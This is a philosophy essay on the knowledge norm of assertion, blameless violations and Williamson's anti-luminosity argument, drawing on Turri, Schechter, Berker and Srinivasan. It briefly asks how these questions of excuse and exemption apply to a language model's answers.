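# Anti-luminosity, blameless violations and the knowledge norm of assertion for AI

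## The knowledge norm of assertion and what counts as an excuse

The knowledge norm of assertion is the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Many philosophers think this rule governs ordinary talk. Their critics offer counterexamples in which a speaker takes every reasonable care and still gets something wrong. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri (2016) describes Maria, a collector who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows to be extremely accurate though not perfect. Someone asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory and finds one listed. Suppose she answers that she has one, and the inventory is wrong.

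Hardly anyone would blame Maria for saying so. Defenders of the knowledge norm hold that she still broke the rule, because her answer was false and nobody can know what is false. On their view, her answer was a blameless violation, so the fact that she deserves no blame doesn't show that she followed the rule. Much of the argument over the norm concerns how much the idea of blameless violations can explain.

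### What the norm requires

Timothy Williamson, the philosopher whose 1996 paper and book *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) set off the current debate, puts the norm as follows, with *p* standing for any statement:

> One must: assert that *p* only if one knows that *p*.

Because of the colon, the "must" covers everything that follows it, so a speaker can comply either by knowing *p* or by not asserting it. The rule makes knowledge necessary for proper assertion, but it doesn't oblige people to say what they know, and other rules, such as those of tact or morality, may still count against saying it. Williamson compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to give it, a comparison Benton takes up in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*.

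Williamson also holds that the norm is constitutive of assertion, roughly as the rules of a game are constitutive of the game. The norm necessarily applies to every assertion, and being subject to it makes an utterance an assertion rather than, say, a conjecture. Someone who asserts something without knowing it still makes an assertion, just as a footballer who handles the ball commits a foul but is still playing football. Gaszczyk, in *Norms of Speech Acts*, adds that Williamson does require speakers to have some sensitivity to the difference between following the norm and breaking it.

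This use of "constitutive" is not the standard one. Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, points out that for John Searle, whose account of such rules is the orthodox one, a constitutive rule works like a definition, and nobody can violate a definition. A chess player who attacks the king but leaves it an escape has failed to give checkmate, rather than given it improperly. Marsili argues that philosophers have conflated two rules. One is a definition, on which to assert *p* is to say it while under an obligation to know it, and the other is the obligation itself. A speaker can break the obligation and still fit the definition. Marsili would drop the word "constitutive", which would make little difference to the question of excuses. What matters for that question is that an assertion made without knowledge is defective but still an assertion. Otherwise Maria would have done nothing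 that called for an excuse.

The main evidence for the norm comes from the way people talk. "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, even one that doesn't mention knowledge, and "You don't know that!" is a sharper version of the same challenge. Both are easy to understand if asserting requires knowing. The norm also explains why sentences of the form "*p*, but I don't know that *p*", which G. E. Moore made famous, sound absurd even though they can be true. To properly assert "It is raining, but I don't know that it is", a speaker would have to know both halves. But one can know only what is true, so if she knew the second half, she would not know the first. She can therefore never properly assert the sentence. Lotteries provide further evidence. Before the draw, it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that her ticket will lose, however long the odds, and many people also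 think that the speaker does not know it will. Benton gives this evidence less weight because some people who accept the norm do not share the intuition about lotteries.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys rival norms that can also account for some of this evidence. Matthew Weiner requires only that the assertion be true, Jennifer Lackey that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and Igor Douven that it be rationally credible. Each rival norm needs a further explanation for at least part of the evidence, and Douven argues that his does about as well as the knowledge norm and is simpler.

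Experiments were meant to help settle whether assertion requires knowledge. In one that Turri reports, participants read about Mallory, who manages a farmers' market and whose employee asks her whether avocados contain vitamin K. Nearly everyone thought she should tell him they do when she was described as knowing it, but almost no one thought so when she was described as not knowing. Across a range of such stories, adding knowledge multiplied the odds of a "should assert" verdict by nearly 350, and the gap remained extremely large when both versions of the story gave Mallory the belief, or gave her evidence for it. The question is still open, although Turri considers it closed. Gaszczyk cites later studies, by Markus Kneer among others, that point toward a norm on which a proper assertion need not even be true.

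### Jones and Smith

The most persistent objection is that the norm is too demanding. Schechter (2017) supports this objection with two cases in *No Need for Excuses*.

Jones glances at his trusty wall clock to check the time. It reads 2:05, and he correctly believes that it is 2:05 in the afternoon. He doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Someone asks him the time, and he says that it is 2:05.

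Smith lives near Thayer Street and knows the area well. A passer-by asks for the fastest way there, and Smith tells him to turn right on Benefit Street and then left on Waterman. Normally that would be correct, but today a water main problem has closed Benefit Street, and Smith has no reason to suspect it.

Smith does not know what he says, because it is false. Jones says something true and has good evidence for it, but most philosophers would deny that he knows the time. His case is a version of one from Bertrand Russell. It is a Gettier case, named after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. On one account, Jones lacks knowledge because his belief is not safe, meaning that it could easily have been false in a closely similar case. If he had looked up five minutes sooner, he would still have read 2:05 and would have been wrong.

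Yet neither man seems to have said anything improper. Each believes what he says on good evidence, and each gives a straight answer to someone who wants one. Jones's answer is even correct, so a listener with an appointment at 2:15 will leave on time. Schechter thinks the answer is exactly as proper as it would have been if the clock had been running. He also doubts that what separates Jones's belief from knowledge is worth much. Someone who miscounts twelve chairs as eleven, and infers that there are fewer than thirty, knows this even though he inferred it from a false belief. If he can have knowledge despite that flaw, it is hard to see why the flaw in Jones's belief should matter so much.

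The cases count against some strict norms more than others. Jones and Smith both violate the knowledge norm. If the norm required only truth, Smith would violate it but Jones would not. Both would satisfy a norm that required reasonable belief, which is the main attraction of such norms.

It is unclear how widely people outside philosophy share the verdict on Jones. Turri ran experiments on several Gettier-style stories and found that ordinary readers disagreed from story to story about whether the character knew. But across the stories, a strong majority gave the same answer to whether the character knew and whether he should speak. Some people who find Jones's answer proper may therefore think that he knows the time, and for them he is not a counterexample to the norm. This defense of the norm does not work for Smith's case.

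### Breaking a rule and deserving blame

Defenders of the norm answer both cases by distinguishing whether an assertion is permitted, which depends on whether the speaker knows, from whether she deserves blame, which depends on whether she acted reasonably given the information she had. Williamson, as Benton reports him, holds that people can reasonably do something impermissible when they reasonably but wrongly believe it is permissible. So when Jones and Smith seem to have done nothing wrong, we may be noticing that they are blameless and mistakenly concluding that their assertions were permitted.

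The distinction between breaking a rule and deserving blame for it is familiar from rules that have nothing to do with speech, so it is not just a device for saving the knowledge norm. Turri gives the example of Brenda, who enters a baking contest that allows only natural sugar as a sweetener. She buys a packet clearly labeled as natural sugar, but because of a mix-up at the factory, the packet contains an artificial sweetener that looks the same. Brenda has broken the rules of the contest, but no one should criticize her for it.

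Almost all of Turri's participants agreed that Brenda deserved no criticism, but about half said she had not broken the rules, even though in the story she had. The same thing happened with Robert, a novice coin collector. A dishonest dealer sells him a doctored 1904 silver dollar as one from 1804, and Robert tells his dinner guests that he owns an 1804 dollar. About half the participants denied that he had made a false statement. The denials disappeared when participants were asked whether Brenda had *unintentionally* broken the rules, or Robert had *unintentionally* said something false. In what Turri calls excuse validation, people who want to clear someone of blame deny plain facts that seem to incriminate that person.

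This weakens one argument against the knowledge norm, that Smith is blameless and so cannot have violated anything, but it gives less support to the norm itself. Everyone who reads the baking story can see that Brenda broke one of the contest's written rules, whereas the rule for assertion is unwritten and what it requires is in dispute. A critic can therefore grant that people sometimes overlook blameless violations and still deny that Smith's answer is one of them.

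Maria's case provides more direct evidence. When Turri told participants that the inventory was right, virtually all of them said that Maria should say she had the watch. When he told them it was wrong, the vast majority said that she should not, although her evidence was the same. In a separate study, Turri let participants choose what Maria should say, and when the inventory was wrong, the most common answer was that she should say she "probably" owned one. People seem to have a sense of "should" that depends on the facts and not only on the speaker's evidence. But these participants knew that the inventory was wrong and Maria did not, so some of them may have been advising her based on what they knew rather than applying a rule of assertion.

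More care would not always make the two assessments agree. Maria could have checked the cabinet, but Williamson argues separately that almost no condition is luminous, meaning that one can be in almost any condition, including knowing something, without being in a position to know that one is in it.

### Justification, excuse and exemption

"Blameless" covers several situations, including excused violations. An excuse removes or reduces blame for a violation without making the act proper. Schechter illustrates this with a promise. I promise to collect a friend from the airport, and my car breaks down on the way through no fault of mine. I have broken my promise, but the breakdown excuses me.

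Suppose instead that the car runs well and I miss the airport because I am driving an injured stranger to the hospital. Now I have a justification, because I had good enough reason to break the promise and would be right to do the same again. Similarly, someone who can save a life by saying something false is justified in saying it, because a moral norm then overrides the knowledge norm. The contrast goes back to J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses*, in which a person who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, while a person who offers an excuse denies being responsible for it.

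Exemption is different from excuse. A four-year-old who promises to feed the cat and forgets may have no excuse, but he doesn't need one, since small children lack the capacities that make blame appropriate. The classic source is Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, which sorts pleas by how they should change the injured party's attitude. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" give her reason not to resent this injury, while she still treats the person who caused it as a fully responsible agent. "He's only a child" gives her reason to see him as someone to manage or train rather than resent. Schechter describes exemption as release from the requirement to comply with the norm. On Strawson's narrower version, only the resentment lapses, which leaves room to say that the child was still bound by his promise and broke it.

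The border between justification and excuse is not settled. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, argues that a person is justified only if she has an undefeated reason for what she does and would have had an excuse even without that reason. On this account, if Jones has both an excuse for answering and an undefeated reason to answer the person who asked, he may be close to being justified, which makes it harder to maintain that his assertion was improper.

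On the standard defense, however, Jones and Smith have only excuses. The comparison with the car is inexact, because the breakdown made it impossible to keep the promise, whereas Jones could easily have complied with the knowledge norm by saying nothing or by saying only that the clock read 2:05. So his excuse has to be that he didn't know he was breaking the norm. Defenders of the norm disagree about what makes this a good excuse. It might be that he reasonably believed what he said, that he reasonably believed he knew it, or that he was doing what a speaker who generally follows the norm would do. Keith DeRose prefers to speak of the "secondary propriety" of such assertions.

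The same questions arise for a language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a question or instruction. The model answers when its reply states something as fact, and abstains when its reply declines to, as with "I don't know". Suppose the knowledge norm governs its answers as it governs Smith's. Then a model that gives a false answer has broken the norm, no matter how good the grounds for that answer were. It might have an excuse, as Smith does, but only if it is the kind of thing that can be blamed. It might be exempt, like the child. Or the useful question might be whether to hold the model to the norm itself, rather than whether to blame it.

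## Williamson's argument that almost no condition is luminous

A speaker who wants to follow the knowledge norm has to tell what she knows from what she doesn't. Williamson argues in chapter 4 of *Knowledge and its Limits* that nobody can always do this, however careful she is. His first example is feeling cold, which seems about as easy to detect in oneself as anything could be. He argues that a person can feel cold without being in a position to know that she does.

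Williamson's argument is about conditions, such as being in pain or knowing a date, which hold or fail to hold of a person at a time. A condition is luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. Someone is in a position to know something if she can know it by attending to the question, without further evidence. So if she is in a position to know it and has done everything she can to settle the question, she does know it. Transparency is stricter than luminosity, because a person is always in a position to know *whether* she is in a transparent condition, even when she is not in it.

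Many conditions are obviously not luminous. In an example from Berker's *Luminosity Regained*, someone who is blind and paralyzed may have hands without being in a position to know it. The natural candidates for luminosity are states of mind, such as being in pain, feeling cold or seeming to see a computer. Williamson first set out his argument in the 1996 paper *Cognitive homelessness*. He calls an area in which nothing is hidden from us a cognitive home, and he thinks that we don't have one. Philosophers have often supposed that we do. Williamson mentions Descartes, who thought it was one's own mind, and Wittgenstein, who extended it to everything that interests philosophers.

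### The cold morning

In Williamson's example, a woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She attends all morning to how cold she feels, so at each moment she knows whatever she is in a position to know about it. The moments are one millisecond apart and are numbered from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon. If dawn is at six, *n* is 21.6 million. The change in how she feels from one moment to the next is far too small for her to notice.

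The argument has four premises:

- Start: at moment 0, she feels cold.
- End: at moment *n*, she does not feel cold.
- Luminosity: if she feels cold at moment *i*, then at moment *i* she knows that she feels cold.
- Margin: if at moment *i* she knows that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at moment *i* + 1.

She feels cold at moment 0. The luminosity premise implies that she knows this, and the margin premise then implies that she still feels cold at moment 1. Repeating these two steps for each moment of the morning leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But she feels hot at noon, so at least one of the premises must be false.

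The start and end premises are part of the story. The luminosity premise combines the claim that feeling cold is luminous with the woman's constant attention. Berker stretches out the process so that her feeling stays constant for a while before each tiny change, which answers the objection that nobody can make up her mind in a millisecond. That leaves a choice between luminosity and the margin premise. Williamson keeps the margin premise and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. At the last moment when the woman feels cold, she is not in a position to know that she does, even though she is attending as hard as she can.

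Similar arguments work for other conditions that can change gradually. A pain can fade imperceptibly, a person's sight can slowly blur until she no longer seems to see a computer, and two words she once used as synonyms can gradually come to differ in meaning for her. Williamson allows for exceptions, such as conditions that hold in every case or in none, but regards them as curiosities. There may be more interesting exceptions. Jenkins argues that Williamson's reasoning applies to states and leaves open whether events and processes, such as judging and deliberating, are luminous. Knowing is a state, so the reasoning still applies to it.

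### Where the margin premise comes from

Someone who finds luminosity more obvious than the margin premise could reject the premise instead. Williamson therefore supports it with the requirement that knowledge be safe. Jones's belief about the time fails this requirement because he could easily have been wrong.

Suppose that at the last moment when the woman feels cold, she believes that she does. A millisecond later her sensations are almost the same, and she cannot detect the difference. If she still believes that she feels cold, she is wrong. So her earlier belief, though true, could easily have been false, and it was not knowledge.

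Berker points out a gap in this reasoning. A belief is unsafe only if the person believes something false in a similar case, and she might not hold the belief in the similar case where it would be false. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the moment she stops feeling cold. Then she never believes it falsely during the morning. One could close the gap by assuming that whenever she believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it at the next, but then she would still believe it at noon.

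Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, closes the gap with a weaker assumption. Safety depends partly on what could easily have happened, so even if the woman happens to change her mind at the right moment, her last true belief is unsafe if she could easily have changed it slightly later. Srinivasan argues that she could have, because people's dispositions to believe are coarse. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999. Likewise, if the woman believes that she feels cold at the last moment when she does, she has some disposition to believe it in the almost identical circumstances of the next moment, when she doesn't. For her last true belief to be safe, even this disposition would have to vanish at the moment the feeling stopped.

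### Knowing without being in a position to know that one knows

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that Williamson's conclusion covers any condition a person can gradually gain or lose, not just sensations, and that knowing something seems to be such a condition. If it is, the argument refutes the KK principle, which in its more careful form says that whoever knows something is in a position to know that she knows it.

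Suppose Nadia learned at school that the Battle of Lepanto took place in 1571, and has not thought about it since. Over forty years her memory of the date fades by a tiny amount each day. At first she knows the date, and by the end she could only guess. There is a last day on which she knows it. Suppose someone asks her on that day whether she knows the date, and she correctly believes that she does.

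If the question had come a day later, her memory would have been fainter by an amount she couldn't detect, and she would still have been disposed to believe that she knew the date of the battle. She might still have given the right date, but her belief that she knew it would have been false, because by then she no longer knew it. Her present belief that she knows the date is therefore true but unsafe, so she is not in a position to know that she knows it.

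The same reasoning applies just past the boundary. Suppose the question comes a day later, and Nadia correctly believes that she doesn't know the date. A day earlier she would have been disposed to believe this too, but falsely. So she doesn't know the date, but she isn't in a position to know that she doesn't. If she answers "1571", she follows the knowledge norm on the earlier day and breaks it on the later one, and she isn't in a position to know on either day which she is doing.

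In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson uses a simple model to make the structure exact. Someone looks from a distance at an unmarked clock face with one hand. Suppose she can tell where the hand points to within 15 minutes either way. When it points to 3:00, she knows only that it is between 2:45 and 3:15, so for all she knows, it points to 3:10. But if it did point to 3:10, she would know only that it was between 2:55 and 3:25, and she would *not* know that it was between 2:45 and 3:15. So when the hand points to 3:00, she knows that it is between 2:45 and 3:15, but for all she knows, she doesn't know this.

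She can know that she knows a less precise claim. When the hand is at 3:00, she knows that she knows that it is between 2:30 and 3:30. Each further level of knowing that she knows widens this range by another quarter of an hour on either side.

People in models of this kind automatically know everything that follows from what they know, so her ignorance doesn't come from bad reasoning. The model is unrealistic in other ways. For example, the observer in effect knows exactly how good her eyesight is. Williamson therefore extends the result to a much wider class of models without that simplification. Greco and Stalnaker, among others, still defend the KK principle. One way to defend it is to build more complex models in which it holds. Williamson replies that the extra complexity needs some reason besides saving the principle.

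### The comparison with sorites paradoxes

An argument that moves by tiny steps from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood looks suspiciously like a sorites paradox. In the classic example, a man with no hair is bald, and one more hair never stops a bald man being bald, so a man with a full head of hair must be bald too. Wong, a critic whom Srinivasan answers, suggests that the margin premise rests on the same kind of mistake. He derives it from the claims that anyone who knows she feels cold does feel cold, and that anyone who feels cold at one moment still feels cold at the next. The second claim is a sorites premise, and nobody should accept it.

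But Williamson relies on safety rather than on that claim. The margin premise also differs from a sorites premise. Williamson notes, as Weatherson reports in *Luminous Margins* (2004), that it leads from *knowing* that one feels cold to merely feeling cold. One can't apply it again to its own result, so the argument can get from dawn to noon only if luminosity turns the feeling back into knowledge at each step.

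The argument doesn't need a vague boundary either. In Srinivasan's example, a person is in some condition if and only if she has at least 100 units of a certain sensation, and she has exactly 100. The boundary is sharp, but she would be disposed to believe that she was in the condition even with very slightly less of the sensation, so she doesn't know that she is in it. Berker rejects the argument for feelings but accepts it for the condition that the temperature outside is below a particular figure. Someone who judges the temperature by how the air feels cannot know that it is below that figure when it is just about to reach it.

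Because "feels cold" is vague, there may be a stretch of the morning when it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. Vogel proposes that a belief is safe enough for knowledge as long as it is not *false* in any similar case, even if it is neither true nor false in some of them. If so, the woman can know that she feels cold right up to the start of that stretch. Srinivasan replies with one of Vogel's own examples. An urn contains some perfectly red chips and some borderline red ones. Someone believes that the drawn chip is red before seeing it, and it happens to be perfectly red. Vogel agrees that this person doesn't know that the chip is red, even though there was no risk of the belief being false. The example therefore seems to count against his proposal.

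### Feelings that are also beliefs

Weatherson accepts that knowledge requires safety, but he thinks Williamson uses the wrong version of it. Suppose someone guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. The sum is 438 in every similar case, but a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Weatherson therefore suggests asking whether the belief itself, which he takes to be a brain state, would be true in similar cases. The guesser is bad at carrying hundreds, so the same brain state could easily have been the false belief that the sum is 338, which makes his guess unsafe.

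This version of safety can allow for luminous feelings. Weatherson describes a Mr. Davis, whose feeling of cold and belief that he feels cold are a single brain state. The belief ends when the feeling does, so it never becomes false. It is safe the whole time he feels cold, and he is in a position to know that he feels cold whenever he does. Mr. Davis also makes ordinary judgments about his feelings by a kind of inner perception, and Weatherson grants that Williamson may be right about those. Weatherson considers it a wide open question whether any real person's feelings work like Mr. Davis's.

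Johnson, in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, defends the luminosity of feelings in another way. If someone asks why you believe that you are in pain, the natural answer is that you just are. Johnson infers that the pain itself warrants the belief. A false belief that you were in pain would have to rest on something else, since there would be no pain. So a true belief of this kind could not have been false on the same basis, which is enough to make it safe on Johnson's version of safety.

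The KK principle is much harder to defend in this way. A person can believe that she knows something when she doesn't, so believing that one knows cannot be the same state as knowing. Weatherson himself concludes that someone can know where to buy the best Guinness without knowing that she knows it. Ramachandran, in *Anti-luminosity*, also rejects the argument about feeling cold but gives a counterexample to the claim that knowing is luminous.

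### Belief and degrees of confidence

Berker's objection resembles Weatherson's but assumes less. It requires only a constitutive connection between feelings and beliefs, one that is part of what they are, and not that they be the same state. The connection must ensure that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes that she does only if she does. If there is such a connection, the woman could not have gone on believing that she felt cold after the feeling stopped. People who think that feelings are luminous usually think so because they accept some connection of this kind, so Berker says that an argument that assumes there is none begs the question against them.

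This objection works against the version of the argument that treats belief as all or nothing. Williamson's official version uses degrees of confidence, and Berker suspects that he chose it to deal with connections of this kind. It relies on a stricter safety requirement, that a person knows something only if it is also true in every similar case in which she is almost as confident of it. At the last moment when the woman feels cold, she is just confident enough to count as believing that she does. A millisecond later she no longer feels cold, but she is almost as confident that she does, though perhaps not confident enough to count as believing it. On the stricter requirement, she therefore did not know that she felt cold even at the last moment when she did.

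Berker thinks that this asks too much, and he invents a unit of felt cold, the freezon, to show why. The woman feels 50 freezons of cold at dawn and −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold falls in step, from 1 to 0, so that if *c* is her confidence and *f* is her feeling in freezons,

> *f* = 100*c* − 50.

She counts as believing that she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8, which happens when her feeling is above 30 freezons. Suppose that she also stops feeling cold at 30 freezons. Her belief and her feeling then end together, and Berker says that her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be. Yet on the stricter requirement, her last belief before the feeling stops is not knowledge. She could meet the requirement if her confidence dropped suddenly when the feeling stopped, but we don't expect such jumps from other reliable things, such as a warning light that takes a moment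 to turn red.

Srinivasan denies that the woman's beliefs are as reliable as they could be, and compares her with Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction of the glass that is full. He counts as believing this once his confidence reaches 50 percent, so his beliefs are always correct. But when a glass is a fifth full, he is still 20 percent confident that it is at least half full, which is a poor estimate.

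Henrietta, who watches glasses drain, is a better judge. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty. It then climbs steeply and reaches 80 percent, her threshold for belief, at exactly the halfway point. But just before that, she is 79 percent confident of something false. If confidence is a willingness to rely on a claim when deciding what to do, she will sometimes act on this claim when it is false. Srinivasan takes this as a reason to deny that Henrietta knows the claim at the moment it becomes true.

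This is a reasonable defense of the stricter requirement for glasses of water, where a person has to detect something outside herself. Srinivasan admits that a defender of luminosity could accept the requirement there and still reject it for feelings, by arguing that we don't detect our own feelings at all. She replies that this would exempt self-knowledge from the usual requirements for knowledge, which would come close to conceding Williamson's point.

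More importantly, Srinivasan also concedes that if Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0 to 80 percent exactly when the glass became half empty, her belief would meet even the stricter requirement, and the condition would be luminous for her. Srinivasan therefore accepts that luminosity is possible, but claims that creatures like us lack it because our beliefs and our confidence don't change that abruptly. In her thesis, *The Fragile Estate* (2013), she describes the issue as "largely an empirical one". It would be an empirical matter for language models too.

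Who is right about feelings makes little difference to the knowledge norm. Berker's objection would apply to knowing only if people who had done everything they could to decide whether they knew something never wrongly believed that they did. Smith, who gave directions along a closed street, is a counterexample. However long he reflects on whether he knows the fastest way to Thayer Street, he will still wrongly believe that he does. The argument about Nadia therefore needs only the simpler kind of safety and the assumption that her beliefs about what she knows don't exactly track her fading memory. It doesn't need degrees of confidence.

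### Doubts about safety

The KK principle would be easier to defend if knowledge did not require safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Neta and Rohrbaugh in which someone pours himself a glass of water and drinks it. The person next to him has just won a lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have slipped a tasteless poison into the glass. The drinker believes that he is drinking pure water, and he could easily have been wrong. Neta and Rohrbaugh say that he still knows he is drinking pure water.

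Berker has reason to welcome a counterexample to safety, but he is not convinced by cases like this one. He says that in each of them it is unclear either that the person has knowledge or that the case in which they would have been wrong is similar enough to count. Perhaps a world with a different lottery result and a poisoner in it is not very similar to ours. But this answer depends heavily on what "similar" means, and Williamson offers no independent definition. He accepts that we judge which cases are similar enough partly by judging who knows what.

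Cohen objects that this makes the argument circular. To judge that the woman's situation a millisecond later is similar enough to matter, one may already have to judge that she can know she feels cold only if she still feels cold then, which is the margin premise. Srinivasan accepts that the argument may be circular, but thinks this is a problem only for someone prepared to deny that two moments a millisecond apart, with almost identical sensations, are very similar. One can therefore keep luminosity, but only by making this implausible denial. The denial seems especially implausible in Nadia's case, where the two situations differ only by one day's fading of a memory and the conclusion is much less surprising.

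### How much the argument shows

At most, the argument shows that a person is sometimes in a condition without being in a position to know it, because she is very close to not being in it. When she is well within the condition, she may have no difficulty knowing that she is in it. Soon after leaving school, for example, Nadia could know that she knew the date of the battle. DeRose has suggested that defenders of luminosity should fall back on the claim that a person is in a position to know that she is in a condition whenever she is not even close to being out of it.

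Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, thinks that people who believe we have privileged access to our own minds can keep more than this. They may mean that our beliefs about our mental states are reliably correct, which the argument does not threaten. At the last moment when the woman feels cold, she may suspend judgment about it, and then she believes nothing false. They may also mean that our mental states are always available for us to know. This second claim has to be weakened, but Merlo argues that it loses only fineness of grain. Even at the last moment, the woman may be in a position to know that she feels *barely* cold, which is a good answer to the question of how cold she feels.

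Merlo compares her to the owner of a weather station that measures everything with high but limited precision. When the wind is blowing at 12.43 miles an hour, the owner may know only that its speed is between 12.3 and 12.5, but nobody would say that the wind was hidden from him. Merlo argues that we could have this kind of access to our minds even if Williamson is right, though he doesn't try to prove that we do.

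Something similar may be true of Nadia. On the last day she knows the date, she may be in a position to know that she remembers it only faintly, and she can say so. But she can learn by introspection only how the memory seems to her, not whether it is still reliable enough to count as knowledge.

She may still have good reason to believe that she knows the date. Berker calls a condition lustrous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to believe with justification that she is. Williamson's argument cannot show that a condition isn't lustrous, because it relies on safety, and justified beliefs don't have to be safe. For example, Berker might be justified in believing that his copy of Williamson's book is on his desk at home, even if a burglar has just taken it.

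Nadia can't tell whether a condition holds because she is so near its boundary. This is borderline ignorance, and it is the only kind that the argument guarantees. Smith has misled ignorance, in which a person is wrong about whether a condition holds because her evidence is misleading, however far she is from the boundary. All Smith's evidence suggests that he knows the way, but he is nowhere near the boundary of knowledge, because what he says about the route is false.

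Misled ignorance is also asymmetric in a way that borderline ignorance is not. Williamson remarks that someone in the bad case may, for all she knows, be in the good one, although someone in the good case knows things that rule out the bad one. On an ordinary day, when Benefit Street is open, Smith knows the fastest way, so he knows something that could not be true if the street were closed. On the day of the water main problem, he cannot tell that anything has changed. Jones with his stopped clock and Maria with her faulty inventory are in the same position. We can see that people can be misled like this without an argument about imperceptible changes, and such an argument cannot show how often it happens.

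## Why every norm can be broken without blame

Smith, Jones and Maria all broke the knowledge norm because of something outside their minds: a closed street, a stopped clock, a mistake in an inventory. A critic who thinks that blameless people can't have broken a rule may conclude that the rule for assertion should depend only on the speaker's own mind. The rule might be to assert only what one believes, or only what one's evidence supports, and all three speakers would then have complied. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, argues that this change can't work, because people can blamelessly break rules about their own minds too.

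### Fred and the two charities

Srinivasan considers norms of a standard form, on which a person ought to do something, or may do it, if and only if a certain condition holds. Her argument has four steps:

1. No condition is transparent. People can't always tell whether a condition holds, even when it is a state of their own minds.
2. So no norm is lucid. A norm is lucid if a competent person who knows it is always in a position to know, of each thing she could do, whether doing it would comply.
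3. So no norm is immune to bad luck. Whatever the norm, a person can end up violating it because she isn't in a position to know what it requires of her.
4. So a competent person who knows a norm can violate it without deserving blame, whatever the norm is.

The first step comes from Williamson's anti-luminosity argument. The second follows because anyone who could always tell what a norm requires could also always tell whether its condition holds. An example explains the other two steps.

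Fred is about to give money to one of two charities, A and B, and he knows he ought to choose the more effective one. He researches both thoroughly, and his evidence suggests that B is more effective, but in fact A is. Fred gives to B, so he does something he ought not to do, although he was eager to do the right thing.

Nobody forced Fred to choose B, so it isn't obvious how he was unlucky. Srinivasan compares him with George, who gives his sick dog a medicine that he has good reason to think will save her. The medicine is toxic and the dog dies. Philosophers usually say that someone like George controls what he does but not what results from it. That doesn't fit Fred, because his violation was the gift itself, not its results. Srinivasan's solution is that a person can control an action under one description without controlling it under another. Fred controlled whether he gave to B, but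 not whether giving to B would be a violation. Srinivasan calls this bad performance luck. By contrast, someone who knows that it is wrong to torture a cat does control whether she does wrong in this way, because she knows what the norm forbids. If no norm is lucid, then for every norm there are situations in which people lack such knowledge.

The step from bad luck to no blame needs a further premise, unrelated to luminosity, that blame depends on the quality of a person's will and not on how things outside her control affect the outcome. Her will is roughly what she cares about and is trying to do. Hume similarly held that we praise actions only as signs of the motives behind them. Fred's will was just as good as it would have been if his research had led him to A.

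Srinivasan finds this premise plausible, but she largely assumes it. She discusses one apparent counterexample, in which someone promises to meet a friend at the airport and then forgets. When the plane lands, the promiser is in no position to know that he should be there, yet he seems to deserve blame. She answers that he has an excuse if he forgot because of a blow to the head, but not if he was negligent.

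### The Alignment View

The argument is against what Srinivasan calls the Alignment View, on which anyone who violates a norm deserves blame unless they lack the necessary capacities or don't know the norm. W. D. Ross came close to this view when he wrote that the notion of obligation strongly suggests that failing to meet an obligation is blameworthy. Matthias Steup similarly claims that a justified belief is one that nobody can justly blame the believer for holding.

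Philosophers who accept the Alignment View have a reason to make norms depend on mental states, since it may seem that no one could break such norms by accident. A norm might only require Fred to give to the charity that he *believes* to be more effective. He could still break it through bad luck if he isn't always in a position to know what he believes. Srinivasan concludes that people would sometimes do what they ought not to even if they were all competent, knew the correct norms and were as motivated as possible to follow them.

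The norm "do whatever you would deserve blame for not doing" looks like an exception, because nobody can break it without deserving blame. But Srinivasan points out that the blame is always for breaking some other norm. If a man promised to feed his neighbor's cat and didn't bother, any blame he deserves is for breaking his promise.

### What anti-luminosity adds

Defenders of the knowledge norm don't need the anti-luminosity argument to show that people can break the norm blamelessly. Even someone who thinks that our own minds are completely open to us can accept that Smith's misleading evidence about a street excuses him. Anti-luminosity matters when one compares the knowledge norm with its rivals.

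Take the rule that one must assert only what one believes. Nadia's memory of the date of the Battle of Lepanto faded over forty years, and we can suppose that her confidence did too. At some point she stopped believing that the battle took place in 1571 and thought it only fairly likely. Asked for the date just afterward, she might have answered "1571" exactly as she would have the day before, without being in a position to know that she was now breaking the rule.

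The rule that one must assert only what one's evidence supports has the same problem. Srinivasan's thesis uses a sample norm that lets a person believe something only if it is at least 0.7 probable on her evidence. A speaker who followed a similar rule for assertion would have to tell a probability of 0.70 from one of 0.69. Srinivasan reports that she is sometimes unsure, even after careful thought, whether she is angry or merely annoyed, and that she very often cannot tell by introspection how probable something is on her evidence.

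It doesn't help to require that people *know* their evidence supports an assertion before they make it. As Srinivasan notes, people can't always tell whether they know something either.

When a critic objects that Smith broke the knowledge norm blamelessly, the norm's defenders can reply that people can blamelessly break the critic's norm too. If the possibility of blameless violations showed that a norm wasn't genuine, there would be no genuine norms. This reply is useful, but it gives no positive reason to accept the knowledge norm. It would work just as well in defense of an implausible rule, such as a rule that people must assert only what will still be true in a hundred years.

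### Ignorance without an excuse

Jessica Brown criticizes this defense of the knowledge norm in *The norm of assertion and blame* (2019). She argues that failures of luminosity do not establish what she calls the pessimistic conclusion, which is that for any norm, someone can be blameless without complying with it or comply with it without being blameless. She also argues that this argument cannot easily be repaired.

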